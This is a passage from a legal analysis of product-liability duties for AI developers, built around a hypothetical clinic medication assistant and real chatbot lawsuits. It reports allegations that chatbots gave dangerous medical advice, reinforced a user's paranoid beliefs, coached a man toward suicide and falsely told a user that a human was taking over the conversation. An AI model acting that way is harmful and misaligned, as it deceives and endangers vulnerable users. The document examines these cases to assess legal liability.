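The developer might argue that the general risk of chatbot mistakes is obvious, because most adults have heard of it, but that argument doesn't extend to more specific risks. A patient may know that chatbots make mistakes but not that this one is unreliable about blood thinners, especially when it answers confidently. A Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI raises the same issue. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

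Whether a disclosure is adequate depends on what it covers, how serious it makes the risk sound and who reads it. A line under every answer saying that AI can make mistakes gives readers no reason to be more careful about a potentially fatal dose than about the spelling of a name.

Proving that a warning would have helped is often the hardest part, because the evidence usually comes from someone looking back after a tragedy. Charbel Habib is suing OpenAI over his 15-year-old son's death by suicide in April 2026. He told The San Francisco Focal that his son would not have touched ChatGPT had he known of a risk (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A jury may believe him, but OpenAI can reply that nobody can be sure. Some states help claimants by presuming that people follow adequate warnings, so the company must show that this person would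 have ignored one. Other states require the claimant to prove that the person would have followed it.

### The duty to warn after sale

A company can learn of a danger after its product is already in use. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability makes a seller liable for harm if a reasonable seller would have given a warning after the sale and this one did not. A reasonable seller would do so if:

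- it knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm
- it can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk
- it can get a warning to them, and they can act on it
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

States differ on whether to follow section 10. One reason for caution is that tracing buyers can be expensive. The maker of a lathe that dealers have resold three times may not know who owns it now. An AI developer that supplies its model through an interface can trace its customers far more easily, because it bills them every month.

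The clinic developer easily meets these conditions for the clinic group. A sample of its stored flags would show that the model was giving patients dangerous answers. The developer knows who the clinic group is and that the group cannot see the scores. An email could prompt the group to add a pharmacist or stop answering questions about drug combinations. Sending one is a trivial burden compared with the risk of a serious bleed.

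"After sale" may not describe this arrangement, because the developer supplies the model again each time the clinic group's software sends a question. The patient could therefore argue that the ordinary duty to warn applied on the day of her answer, judged in light of everything the developer had learned by then. The developer could reply that it sells a service and that section 10 concerns products. Even if a court agreed, it would still have to decide under negligence law whether a reasonable company in the developer's position would have warned.

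Section 10 matters more for a downloadable model, because the developer publishes it once and may not know who has it. If later tests show that the model confuses two drugs with similar names, the developer can update the model's page and write to known users, but it cannot reach everyone.

### General and specific warnings

Product law developed around goods that leave the maker's hands. The maker of a drug or a ladder learns from tests and accident reports how the product endangers users as a group, and it prints the same warning for all of them. In *T.H.*, the evidence against the drug included experiments on rats, reviews of earlier research and a 1997 letter from an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). None of it concerned the claimants' mother, who took the drug ten years after the letter, so no label could have warned her that she in particular was in danger.

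The clinic developer has information of that general kind, but its detector has also scanned the specific answer going to the patient. Because the detector runs before the answer is delivered, the developer can warn the patient who needs it when she needs it, which a printed label cannot do.

The developer could also tell each customer what it has found in that customer's own traffic, such as the clinic group's roughly 518 flags a month. This would be more specific than a notice to everyone but broader than an alert about one answer.

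| Warning | Example | What the developer needs to know | Support in existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| To every customer | "The model can give dangerous advice about drug combinations." | That models of this type make such errors | Strong |
| To one customer | "Last month we flagged 518 of your assistant's answers. Our sample suggests that about 18 were dangerous." | How many answers it flagged, and how often its flags are right | Good, where courts recognise a duty to warn after sale or apply negligence |
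| About one answer | "This answer may be unsafe. Ask a pharmacist before you take these drugs together." | The score for that answer | Unsettled |

A flag can be useful evidence that the developer should have given any of the three warnings. Months of stored flags are at least as good evidence for the first two as for the third, although someone who reads "the system flagged this answer" may assume the claim must be about that one.

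### Whether the law stretches to a single answer

The wording of the rules allows for a duty to warn about a single answer. The Restatement's definition of a warning defect does not say that every user must get the same warning. Section 10 goes further, making the duty depend partly on whether the seller can identify the people to warn. Manufacturers already issue warnings about only some units. For example, a carmaker that discovers weak bolts in one week's production writes to the owners of those cars, not to everyone who bought the model.

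The pharmacy cases provide a second argument. In *Happel*, the duty to warn depended on the pharmacy's knowledge of one customer's allergies. The case shows that courts can handle a duty that depends on information a computer stored about one person, although it was a negligence case about a pharmacist and does not settle what product law requires of a manufacturer.

Developers have good arguments against the extension. A warning defect is normally a flaw in the product as sold, so every copy lacks the same warning. Here, the complaint is that the developer failed to warn on one occasion, which looks more like careless service than a defective product. The distinction in *Garcia* between an app's design and the ideas it expresses also helps developers, because a warning about one answer depends heavily on what that answer says.

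Developers can also point out that a duty to warn about each flagged answer would be more burdensome than a drug maker's duty to warn. A drug maker can study the evidence, write a label and update it when the evidence changes. The developer's duty would apply to every conversation for as long as the service ran. Most of the warnings would be attached to harmless answers, because most of the clinic detector's flags are false alarms.

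A more basic objection is that a company that finds a dangerous item should fix or withhold it, not supply it with a warning. A carmaker that finds a weak bolt before delivery replaces it. On this view, a patient who complains that a flagged answer carried no warning is really objecting to its delivery, which is a claim about design. The objection is convincing if the detector is nearly always right. But if most of its flags are false, withholding every flagged answer would deprive many patients of sound advice, and a warning could be the more sensible precaution.

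Courts may be able to avoid some of this argument about categories. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes an approach in which courts ask whether a particular feature works like something product law already covers, such as a warning or a safeguard, instead of deciding whether all software is a product. An alert triggered by a score is a good example of such a feature. Chambers adds that a company that eventually wins on the law can still have to disclose its internal testing and risk assessments long before trial.

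On balance, the patient should use negligence for the claim that the answer in her case needed a warning, because courts in negligence cases routinely decide what a company should have done with the information it had on a particular day. She could use either negligence or product law for the claim that the developer should have told its customers about a pattern of drug errors. That claim does not depend on whether the flag on her answer was reliable.

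### When another company's product did the harm

In *T.H.*, twins sued a company that had not made the drug their mother took. She went into hospital in September 2007 with signs of premature labour. Her doctors prescribed terbutaline, an asthma drug often used to delay labour, although the FDA had never approved it for this. The twins were diagnosed with autism by the age of five. They alleged that the drug had damaged their brains before birth and that the label should have warned of the risk.

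Their mother had taken generic versions made by two other companies. Novartis had made the brand-name version, Brethine, but stopped in December 2001 and sold its rights to another company. Novartis argued that it owed nothing to people who took someone else's drug six years later.

The Supreme Court of California disagreed because the brand-name manufacturer controlled the label. Only that manufacturer could strengthen a warning without waiting for the FDA's approval. Federal law required generic manufacturers to copy the brand-name label exactly, and so protected them from state-law claims over inadequate warnings. The court therefore held that the brand-name manufacturer owed a duty of reasonable care over the label to patients who took either the brand-name or the generic drug. Selling the rights to the drug did not automatically end Novartis's liability for its own earlier negligence.

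The court was deciding only whether the twins could state a valid claim, so it assumed their allegations were true. It did not find that terbutaline causes autism or that Novartis had been careless. The twins would still have to connect a missing warning in 2001 to a prescription in 2007. According to the lower appeal court, they had to allege that a warning added before the sale would have stayed on the label and that the doctor would not have prescribed the drug as a result. Most courts in other states that have considered the question have refused to hold brand-name manufacturers liable for generic drugs.

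*T.H.* is most useful to the clinic's patient if the clinic group is treated as the maker of the medication assistant. The developer could then say, like Novartis, that someone else's product hurt her. She could answer that only the developer could attach a warning to the score, because only the developer had it. The comparison is weaker for general warnings, because the clinic group was free to tell patients that the assistant made mistakes about drugs, whereas federal law barred the generic manufacturers from writing their own label.

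Control is harder to locate when a deployer modifies the model. Four versions of the clinic case show how much depends on the arrangement:

- **The clinic group retrains the model on the developer's servers.** The developer still runs the detector and can still attach warnings to answers. *T.H.* supports a duty here, even though the clinic group changed the model.
- **The clinic group downloads a model and retrains it, which creates a new danger.** Li and colleagues found that a medical adaptation of one open model gave unsafe content far more often than the original. The original developer neither made that change nor controls what the clinic group tells patients. *T.H.* gives the patient little help.
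- **The downloaded model already had the danger.** Suppose that the developer knew the original model often approved unsafe drug combinations and left this out of its documentation, and that the clinic group relied on the documentation. The omission then carries over into the new product, much as the gap in Brethine's label carried over to the generic drug. But no law made the clinic group copy the documentation, and it could have run its own tests.
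- **The developer withdraws the model, but copies stay in use.** *T.H.* suggests that leaving the business does not cancel responsibility for a warning that was missing at the time. It does not follow that the developer must keep testing a model it no longer supplies.

The twins also relied on section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's earlier summary. Under it, a person who carelessly gives false information is liable for physical harm that results when someone reasonably relies on it, including harm to third parties whom the speaker should have expected to be in danger. If the clinic developer told the clinic group in its sales documents that the model was reliable on drug interactions, the patient could use this rule even if she had never read them. The rule would be harder for her to use if the developer had said nothing about drugs.

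### Detection records in the chatbot lawsuits

Plaintiffs are already using detection records to argue that AI companies knew of a danger. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, including 181 with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI had the technology to stop the conversations or send them for human review, and that it used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

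OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that the company tells users to check the chatbot's answers before relying on them.

If the allegation is true, 377 flags are much stronger evidence than one. A detector with the clinic example's false positive rate of 0.5 per cent would have to read about 75,000 harmless messages to produce that many false alarms. This assumes that errors are independent, and they may not be, since a novelist writing about a suicidal character could set off the same detector every evening. But a reviewer who read a few of the conversations could tell the novelist from a boy in danger, so a long run of flags is at least a strong reason to review the conversations.

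OpenAI's reply is relevant to whether it gave a warning, but it also helps the family argue that OpenAI knew of the danger, because a chatbot that repeatedly directs someone to seek help has responded to signs of danger. Telling a user to call a crisis line warns him about his own condition, but it does not warn him that the chatbot may make that condition worse, which is the risk at the centre of these lawsuits. It also gives his parents no warning.

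In a similar case, Joel Gavalas sued Google in March 2026 after the suicide of his son Jonathan, 36, who had come to believe that the company's Gemini chatbot was sentient. According to the Miami Herald, the lawsuit alleges that Google's system flagged Jonathan's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content but Google never restricted it, and that Gemini lacked proper warnings about its potentially dangerous behaviour. Google responded that Gemini had made clear that it was AI and had referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

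The 38 flags may not show that Google knew of a suicide risk. IBTimes UK describes them as "sensitive query" markers for self-harm, violence or illegal activity. A court would need to know how many belonged to each category, since a marker for illegal activity would be little evidence that Google knew of that risk. Fortune (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges no self-harm detection was triggered. Both claims could be true if one system labelled messages and another was supposed to intervene, but the family would have to explain this.

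It is also uncertain whether anyone read the exchanges. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that no human reviewed them, but O'Brien (2026) reports that the family's lawyer said it was unclear whether reviewers ever saw the worst conversations. Google's access logs should show whether anyone did. If nobody did, this is a case of recorded detection, and the family has a better argument for constructive knowledge than for actual knowledge.

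Other plaintiffs complain that the systems detected too little. Seven plaintiffs suing OpenAI in California said in a joint court filing that ChatGPT "frequently fails to detect or appropriately respond to signs of acute distress". A company whose system misses danger should warn users and their families not to count on the chatbot to recognise a crisis, while a company that spots danger and stays silent has a specific person to warn about.

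A false reassurance can be worse than either, because someone who believes that help is coming has less reason to look for it elsewhere. According to McGuireWoods, the *Shamblin* complaint alleges that ChatGPT falsely told the user that it was handing the conversation over to a human.

Some claims go beyond warning the user. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI officials overrode a safety team's recommendation to refer the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account to the authorities. The article also reports that OpenAI disputes what the suits say about its decision-making. These claims depend on whether a company must act to protect people other than its users.

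### Where the California cases stand

Courts have not yet decided how much such records prove. Most of the California cases are in one coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431, which lets a single judge manage similar lawsuits from different counties. The San Francisco Superior Court's order of 3 February, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), coordinated 12 cases, including *Raine* and *Shamblin*, and paused them until a judge could be assigned. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines opposed it.

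Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that the proceeding included about two dozen suits in July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more soon. By 1 December, there were 33 before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal. A central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would defeat the strict liability claims but leave the negligence claims. The allegations in *Raine* about flagged messages remain unproven.

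Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his paranoid beliefs. His mother's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his own estate sued in federal court, where a judge has commented on knowledge, though only in passing. According to Hagens Berman, the law firm representing Soelberg's estate, the suit alleges that OpenAI failed to warn consumers about false or misleading information and that his family remained unaware of the danger.

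OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the federal case because it largely overlapped with the state case. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. He did not decide whether OpenAI had failed to warn anyone or caused either death.

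One of his reasons, about what the defendants knew, is still useful. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as writing that failure to warn depends on the defendants' knowledge of the risk, "actual or constructive", and that the risk of Soelberg harming himself may not be the same as the risk of him harming his mother. If other judges take this view, a plaintiff will have to show that the flags concerned the kind of harm that occurred. For example, many flags for violent language would do little to show that a developer knew its model gave bad advice about warfarin.

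### What the developer should have told the clinic group

The developer of the clinic's assistant scored medical answers for danger, so its flags cover the kind of harm the patient suffered. Before the assistant went live, the developer should have told the clinic group how often the model gave dangerous medical answers and which subjects it handled worst. At the example's error rate, "expect about 20 dangerous answers a month" would be a much more informative warning than "the model can make mistakes".

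The developer should also have explained that it delivered some answers even after its detector flagged them. A customer who hears that a supplier screens medical answers may well assume that the supplier blocks the bad ones. Once the assistant was running, the developer should have reported what it found in the clinic group's traffic and told the group about any update that made drug errors more common.

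The clinic group might not have acted on any of this. Its managers will probably testify that they would have, particularly if the patient is suing them too, but what they did before the injury is better evidence. If the group had already turned down a drug interaction checker because of the price, or ignored an earlier report of errors, the developer could argue that another warning would have changed nothing. If the group had once switched off a different feature after hearing about a fault, the patient could credibly reply that it would have acted on this warning too. Other customers' responses would also help. If a hospital had added a pharmacist after the developer told it about the same problem, that would suggest what a careful clinic group would have done.

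The patient also needs to show that earlier months' flags had already revealed the pattern, because a report on this month's flags that arrived next month would have come too late for her. Evidence from the developer's other health customers helps her, since their assistants' answers would have revealed the pattern even if the clinic group's assistant had started only a week before.

An alert about her own answer could still have helped after delivery, since four days passed before she went to hospital. The developer may not know who she is, but the clinic group does, so the alert would have to go to the group. Sending every flag would be too much for its staff to review. If the developer first used the slower second check described earlier, about 41 flags a month would remain, about 16 of them correct. Thirty clinics could reasonably be expected to review that many. This assumes that the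 second check would have kept the flag on the warfarin answer and that someone at the clinics would have looked at it promptly.

### What the developer should have told the patient

The patient only needed to know not to take ibuprofen with warfarin before speaking to a pharmacist or doctor. The clinic group could have given general advice like this on the assistant's opening screen. Only the developer could have added a warning based on the score. The group could have shown such a warning only if the developer had sent it the score or put the warning in the answer.

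A general notice that the assistant can make mistakes would probably have made little difference. She had asked a sensible question and received a direct answer from her own clinic's assistant, and she could not have known from such a notice that this answer was wrong. A specific warning had a much better chance of helping, although how often people follow such warnings is a separate question.

The patient has unusually good evidence that she would have followed a warning. She wrote her question before anything had gone wrong, and it shows that she wanted to know whether the drugs were safe together before taking them. Habib, by contrast, can only say what he believes his son would have done. The developer could still try to prove that the patient would have bought the ibuprofen anyway, for instance if she had previously taken it against her doctor's advice.

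The developer had no duty to mention the patient's ulcer, because it could not have known about it. It could have told the clinic group that the model answered without seeing patients' records, but the group already knew this because it had built the assistant that way. If the ulcer had been the only reason the answer was dangerous, the patient's claim for failure to warn would be mainly against the clinic group.

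## Decide whether a warning is enough or the design must change

A developer that gives every required warning can still lose a design claim. The clinic developer could have added a line under the warfarin answer telling the patient to ask a pharmacist, or it could have withheld the answer. If both precautions were available, a court has to decide whether the warning, the weaker of the two, was enough.

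### Why a warning does not replace a safer design

In 1965, the American Law Institute said that a warning could make a dangerous product acceptable. Comment j to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts allowed a seller to assume that people would read and follow a warning, and a product that was safe for anyone who did so was not defective. The Institute abandoned this position in 1998. Comment l to section 2 of the Restatement (Third) requires a company to design a risk out of its product if it reasonably can and a warning would leave much of the risk in place. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on whether warnings can make up for dangerous designs, describes an obvious conflict between the two comments.

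The Institute illustrates the newer rule with a worker who loses his balance on the back step of a moving garbage truck and catches his foot in the compactor. The truck had a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. The worker can still argue that the truck needed a safety guard, because a warning cannot stop a person from slipping.

The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) concerned a 16-inch tyre that exploded while Roberto Martinez was fitting it to a 16.5-inch wheel. A clear label on the tyre told him never to do this, mentioned severe injury or death, and showed a worker flying through the air. Martinez did not claim that the label was inadequate, but objected to the design of the bead, the steel-wired edge that holds a tyre to the wheel. Goodrich had used several thin strands with a weak point where the ends joined, and he argued that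 a single thicker strand would not have broken. The jury agreed and awarded his family $5.5 million in compensation.

Martinez's mistake was easy to make. He had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same wheel, so he assumed the wheel was 16 inches too. A colleague testified that the shop's tyre-changing machine, which would have held the tyre in place, did not work. At trial, Goodrich's own engineer agreed that people will always encounter the design even if they don't see a warning.

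The Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict five to four. The dissenting judges thought the label made the tyre reasonably safe, and pointed to how few accidents had been reported with tyres that carried it. Goodrich also argued that 33 of the 34 other lawsuits the jury heard about involved tyres without the picture. This record is some evidence that a vivid warning prevents injuries. The majority accepted that the accident record was relevant and might persuade many juries, but would not let the label decide the case automatically.

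ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety, sets a similar order of preference. Designers first remove a hazard, then guard against whatever remains, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. The clinic developer would first train its model not to make mistakes about drug combinations, then block high-scoring answers to guard against the remaining mistakes, and only then rely on a caution under the answer.

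Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act makes this order a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as is technically feasible. Where appropriate, it must then adopt measures to control the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The article might not cover the clinic developer. A medication assistant is high-risk only if it meets the Act's criteria, for instance as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Even then, the duty falls on the provider of the whole system, which could be the clinic group if it put the assistant into service under its own name.

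A safer design is usually better than a warning because it can work without anyone's cooperation. *Fixing Failure to Warn* (Twerski and Henderson, 2015) compares air bags with seat belts. A seat belt protects only people who buckle it, but an air bag also protects a driver who has never thought about safety. A warning is like a seat belt because someone has to notice it and act. In *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations* (1994), Howard Latin used research on how people think to argue that warnings should only supplement a design that is already reasonably safe. The Texas Supreme Court has cited his article.

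A caution under the warfarin answer would also have been weakened by contradicting the answer. The patient would have read that the two drugs were safe together, and then that she should check with a pharmacist before taking them. Goodrich at least did not put its warning label alongside a claim that the tyre would fit.

### The problem of too many warnings

In a 1990 article, Twerski and Henderson, who later drafted the 1998 Restatement for the Institute, criticised warning claims for a different reason. They called the law of failure to warn an "empty shell" because a plaintiff could reach a jury merely by asserting that a warning was inadequate. Plaintiffs who challenged a design usually had to identify a better one, but many courts did not require those who challenged a warning to propose better wording or prove that it would have helped.

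In their 2015 article, Twerski and Henderson illustrate the problem with a Maryland case in which a girl poured cologne onto a lit candle to scent it and the flames burned her friend. The state's highest court upheld a verdict against the cologne's maker for failing to warn that it was flammable, although nobody had proposed a specific label. A large red label would have exaggerated the danger, since the vapour catches fire only within a quarter of an inch of a flame, and the girls might not have noticed a small one. Twerski and Henderson now argue that plaintiffs should have to describe a "reasonable alternative warning" in detail. The clinic's patient could meet this stricter test, because she can specify what the caution should have said, where it should have appeared and which answers should have carried it.

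Extra warnings also make existing ones less effective. Bexis (2014), on a blog that sides with drug and device makers, quotes several courts on this problem. A California court predicted that requiring warnings in all instances would invite "mass consumer disregard and ultimate contempt for the warning process". A federal appeals court reasoned that each extra item "dilutes the punch of every other item". The clinic developer's detector reduces this problem by limiting cautions to flagged answers, but a patient who has checked several flagged answers and found nothing wrong may still ignore the next caution.

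In *Resolving the Dilemma of Nonjusticiable Causation in Failure-to-Warn Litigation*, Twerski and Cohen (2010) draw on social science research to argue that an injured person can almost never prove that a better warning would have prevented the injury. If they are right, the clinic's patient has a reason to prefer a design claim. She would still have to prove that she took the ibuprofen because of the answer, but not that she would have noticed, believed and followed a warning.

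### Whether warnings change what people do

Medicine has long used automated warnings, and clinicians ignore a large share of them. *Overrides of Medication Alerts in Ambulatory Care* (Isaac, Weissman and colleagues, 2009) covers 233,537 alerts that an electronic prescribing system showed to 2,872 clinicians in three US states. The clinicians accepted 9.2 per cent of alerts about drug interactions and 23 per cent of alerts about allergies. Severity made little difference, since they accepted only 10.4 per cent of alerts about the most serious interactions.

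Override rates vary between systems, and an override is often correct. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode about 53 per cent of 157,483 alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half of them appropriate. The share was 92 per cent for allergy alerts, but only 12 per cent for alerts about kidney function. The override rate alone therefore does not show how many dangerous prescriptions got through.

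Both studies are older than today's AI models and concern professionals rather than patients. Research on AI users suggests that the wording of a warning matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

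Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer and two other ways of making people more careful. They asked 400 people either to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test or to estimate quantities in pictures. Each person answered alone, saw a language model's advice and then answered again. The three methods reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, but generally did not make them better at deciding when to rely on the model. A general disclaimer can likewise make patients doubt sound advice as well as dangerous advice.

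Patients often see no warning at all. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put medical questions to models released in different years. The share of language model answers that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent in 2022 to just under 1 per cent in 2025.

These experiments suggest that the clinic developer would have done better to have the model express doubt about the flagged answer than to put a standard line under every answer, though some patients would still have taken the ibuprofen. The experiments did not test patients deciding whether to take a real drug.

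### When a disclaimer protects the developer

Disclaimers have helped a developer win in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia trial judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. One reason was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT carried warnings about its accuracy and the journalist had access to the real complaint and soon found that the accusation was false. The judge also found that Walters had not shown any actual damage, and that there was no adequate evidence that OpenAI had been careless, partly because of its efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them.

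A developer can fairly cite *Walters* to show that a warning affects both what users may reasonably believe and how careful the company was. But the case is much weaker authority in a dispute about physical injury. A defamation claim depends on how a reader would understand a statement, so a disclaimer bears directly on it. The journalist in *Walters* could also compare the output with a court document, and nobody acted on the false accusation. The clinic's patient took the drug after asking a question she could not answer herself.

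Whether a warning is enough also depends on the purpose of the service. ChatGPT is a general tool, and in its reply to the Raine family, OpenAI relies on having advised users to check answers. The clinic group offers its assistant so that patients can ask about their medicines, and a notice telling them not to rely on its answers would contradict that purpose.

Developers have a better defence when blocking an answer could itself cause harm. A patient with a fever at two in the morning who gets no answer may guess, go without medicine she needs or find a worse source. In *Martinez*, the Texas Supreme Court accepted the principle that a design is not a safer alternative if it would create dangers as great as those it removes. Goodrich argued that a mismatched tyre with a stronger bead would survive fitting and could then burst on the road, but its witnesses could not name anyone injured in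 this way. A developer that makes a similar argument should produce evidence of what patients did after it blocked their answers.

When the assistant blocks an answer, it could still tell the patient that it cannot answer safely and give her the number of a pharmacist who can. She would still lose time, but she would be less likely to turn to a worse source than if she received only a refusal.

### The reasonable alternative design test

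A design defect, as defined earlier, depends on whether there was a reasonable alternative design. According to Twerski and Henderson, most US courts require the plaintiff to identify a specific alternative that was available when the company supplied the product, and to prove that it would have reduced or prevented the injury.

In *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak*, the Texas Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is liable only if both a safer alternative exists and the product's risks outweigh its usefulness. The Texas Legislature requires the claimant to prove that a safer alternative existed.

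Experts disagree about how widely courts apply the test. Twerski and Henderson surveyed every US jurisdiction and found that an overwhelming majority required an alternative design. McConnell (2025), who also writes on the defence lawyers' blog, reports that most states require one, although Pennsylvania does so only in negligence cases. But Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes the Restatement's version as especially demanding and not widely adopted. She says most courts instead use some form of risk-utility test, which weighs a design's benefits against its dangers. The disagreement matters little to the clinic's patient, because she can identify an alternative and would want to do so under either test.

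Martinez's expert had to show that a better tyre was possible. He relied on a rival's 1955 patent application, which described the weakness in the older bead, and on competitors that had adopted stronger beads by the early 1980s. The clinic's patient can point to the developer's own detector. The developer had already built this difficult part of a blocking system and needed only a rule for acting on high scores and replacement text for blocked answers.

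A working detector is weaker evidence that the developer could have rewritten the answer. The model might repeat its mistake on a second attempt. The detector could also score the new version, but it misses 10 per cent of dangerous answers and may be especially likely to miss a repeated error. To show that rewriting was feasible, the patient would need tests of how often second attempts were correct.

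Escalation means holding a flagged answer until a pharmacist has read it. The detector makes this possible by identifying which answers to hold, but the developer or the clinic group would also need enough pharmacists to read them. The patient would have to wait, perhaps until morning. Waiting would be acceptable for a question about a sore back but not for one about an overdose, which should prompt immediate advice to call an emergency service.

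Even if blocking was feasible, the developer can argue that withholding so many harmless answers would have been unreasonable. The patient can respond by proposing a narrower design, without having to defend the 0.80 threshold at which the developer stored flags. Blocking only answers that scored 0.90 or more would have stopped hers, which scored 0.92, and probably far fewer harmless ones than blocking at 0.80.

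She does have to propose an adjustment to the existing product. Twerski and Henderson explain that courts do not require a company to sell an entirely different kind of product, so the patient could not argue that the clinic group should have offered a telephone line staffed by doctors instead of a chatbot. They also note that changing one element of a design usually affects many others, which makes alternatives hard to assess. A claim that the developer should have retrained the model faces this problem, because retraining could improve answers about warfarin but worsen answers about insulin. A block is easier to assess because it leaves the model unchanged.

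The developer might answer that its model is only a component and that the faulty design was the clinic group's. Sharkey argues, in line with the component rule in *Garcia*, that a model's developer may still be liable. She compares AI with the turbines in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, to which another company added asbestos parts after they left their maker. The US Supreme Court held that the turbine maker could be responsible for failing to warn of the danger, partly because the maker of the main product is often better placed to warn than the maker of the parts. *DeVries* concerned warnings, so it only indirectly supports a claim that the developer should have blocked the answer. But Sharkey's argument fits the clinic case fairly well, since the developer ran the detector as part of its system and the clinic group could not change the detector's settings.

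If the developer starts blocking flagged answers after the injury, the patient may not be able to use the change as evidence. The Texas Supreme Court let Martinez's jury hear that Goodrich had later adopted the stronger bead in another type of tyre, because the Texas rule at the time did not exclude such evidence in strict liability cases. Federal courts generally exclude later safety measures as proof of a defect, but may admit them to show that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. The stored flag avoids this problem because the developer's system recorded it before the injury.

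### Whether the Gilead ruling protects developers

A developer that left its detector unable to block answers may compare itself with a drug company that had not yet released a safer drug. The California Supreme Court refused to impose a duty on such a company in the *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, decided on 3 August 2026.

Gilead Sciences won approval for TDF, an HIV drug, in 2001. It then began testing a related drug, TAF, which it hoped would work at a lower dose. The first trial of TAF in people lasted 14 days and had 30 participants, 20 of whom took TAF. Gilead stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval in 2015. People who had taken TDF sued over damage to their kidneys, bones and teeth. They alleged that Gilead knew TAF was safer and had held it back until TDF's patent was close to expiring, to protect TDF's sales. Gilead replied that the early trial had not shown TAF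 to be better.

The plaintiffs conceded that TDF was not defective, and some patients still prefer it. They claimed that Gilead had been negligent in not bringing out TAF sooner. The court had "substantial doubt" that California law recognises such a duty, but did not decide whether a manufacturer can ever be liable in negligence for harm from a product without a defect. It held that even if a wider duty exists, drug makers are exempt from it in this situation.

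The majority reasoned that a company cannot know whether an experimental drug is safer until it has completed large trials. Fewer than one in eight drugs that enter clinical trials are approved. Whether Gilead's delay injured a patient also depended on what regulators, doctors and patients would have decided. The burden would have been heavy, since Gilead had estimated that finishing the trials and bringing TAF to market would cost about $100 million.

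Chief Justice Guerrero agreed with the result but would have reached it more directly. She argued that California precedent has always required proof of a defect in such cases, so the plaintiffs' concession ended their claim. Justice Kruger, who joined the majority, wrote separately to stress that the court had assumed a wider duty only for the sake of argument.

Justice Evans dissented, arguing that a jury should decide what Gilead knew and whether its delay was reasonable, as juries do in other complicated cases. The court could have recognised a duty without finding that Gilead had breached it. She also emphasised that Gilead controlled the tenofovir drugs and that some patients needed one to stay alive. The majority had worried that the plaintiffs' theory could make a carmaker liable for not introducing automatic emergency braking sooner. Evans replied that a driver can choose another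 car, whereas a patent can leave patients with no other source of a drug.

Unlike the Gilead plaintiffs, the clinic's patient would argue that the product was defective, because the assistant had no block. The California Supreme Court expressly left such claims open, and gave the example of a plaintiff who shows that a drug was negligently designed because a better design was available. Guerrero noted that the law already makes manufacturers consider reasonable alternatives. The factors she listed include the likelihood and gravity of the danger, the feasibility and cost of a safer design, and its disadvantages for consumers. Under California's risk-benefit test for strict liability, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

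The detector in the example also differs from TAF in that it was already scoring every answer, the developer could measure its accuracy within days, and no regulator had to approve it before it could block answers. The majority distinguished the duty it rejected from a duty to market "an already developed and approved safer drug". That distinction suggests that the stage of development matters, though it does not establish that the second duty exists.

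*Gilead* would help the developer more if the developer had been testing a new model that made half as many drug errors, and the patient claimed that it should have released that model sooner. The developer could reply that early tests often miss new kinds of error, much as early drug trials miss rare side effects. The same argument would protect a developer that had just begun running a new detector, without blocking anything, to learn how often it was wrong. The argument weakens once the developer has months of results and leaves the setting unchanged.

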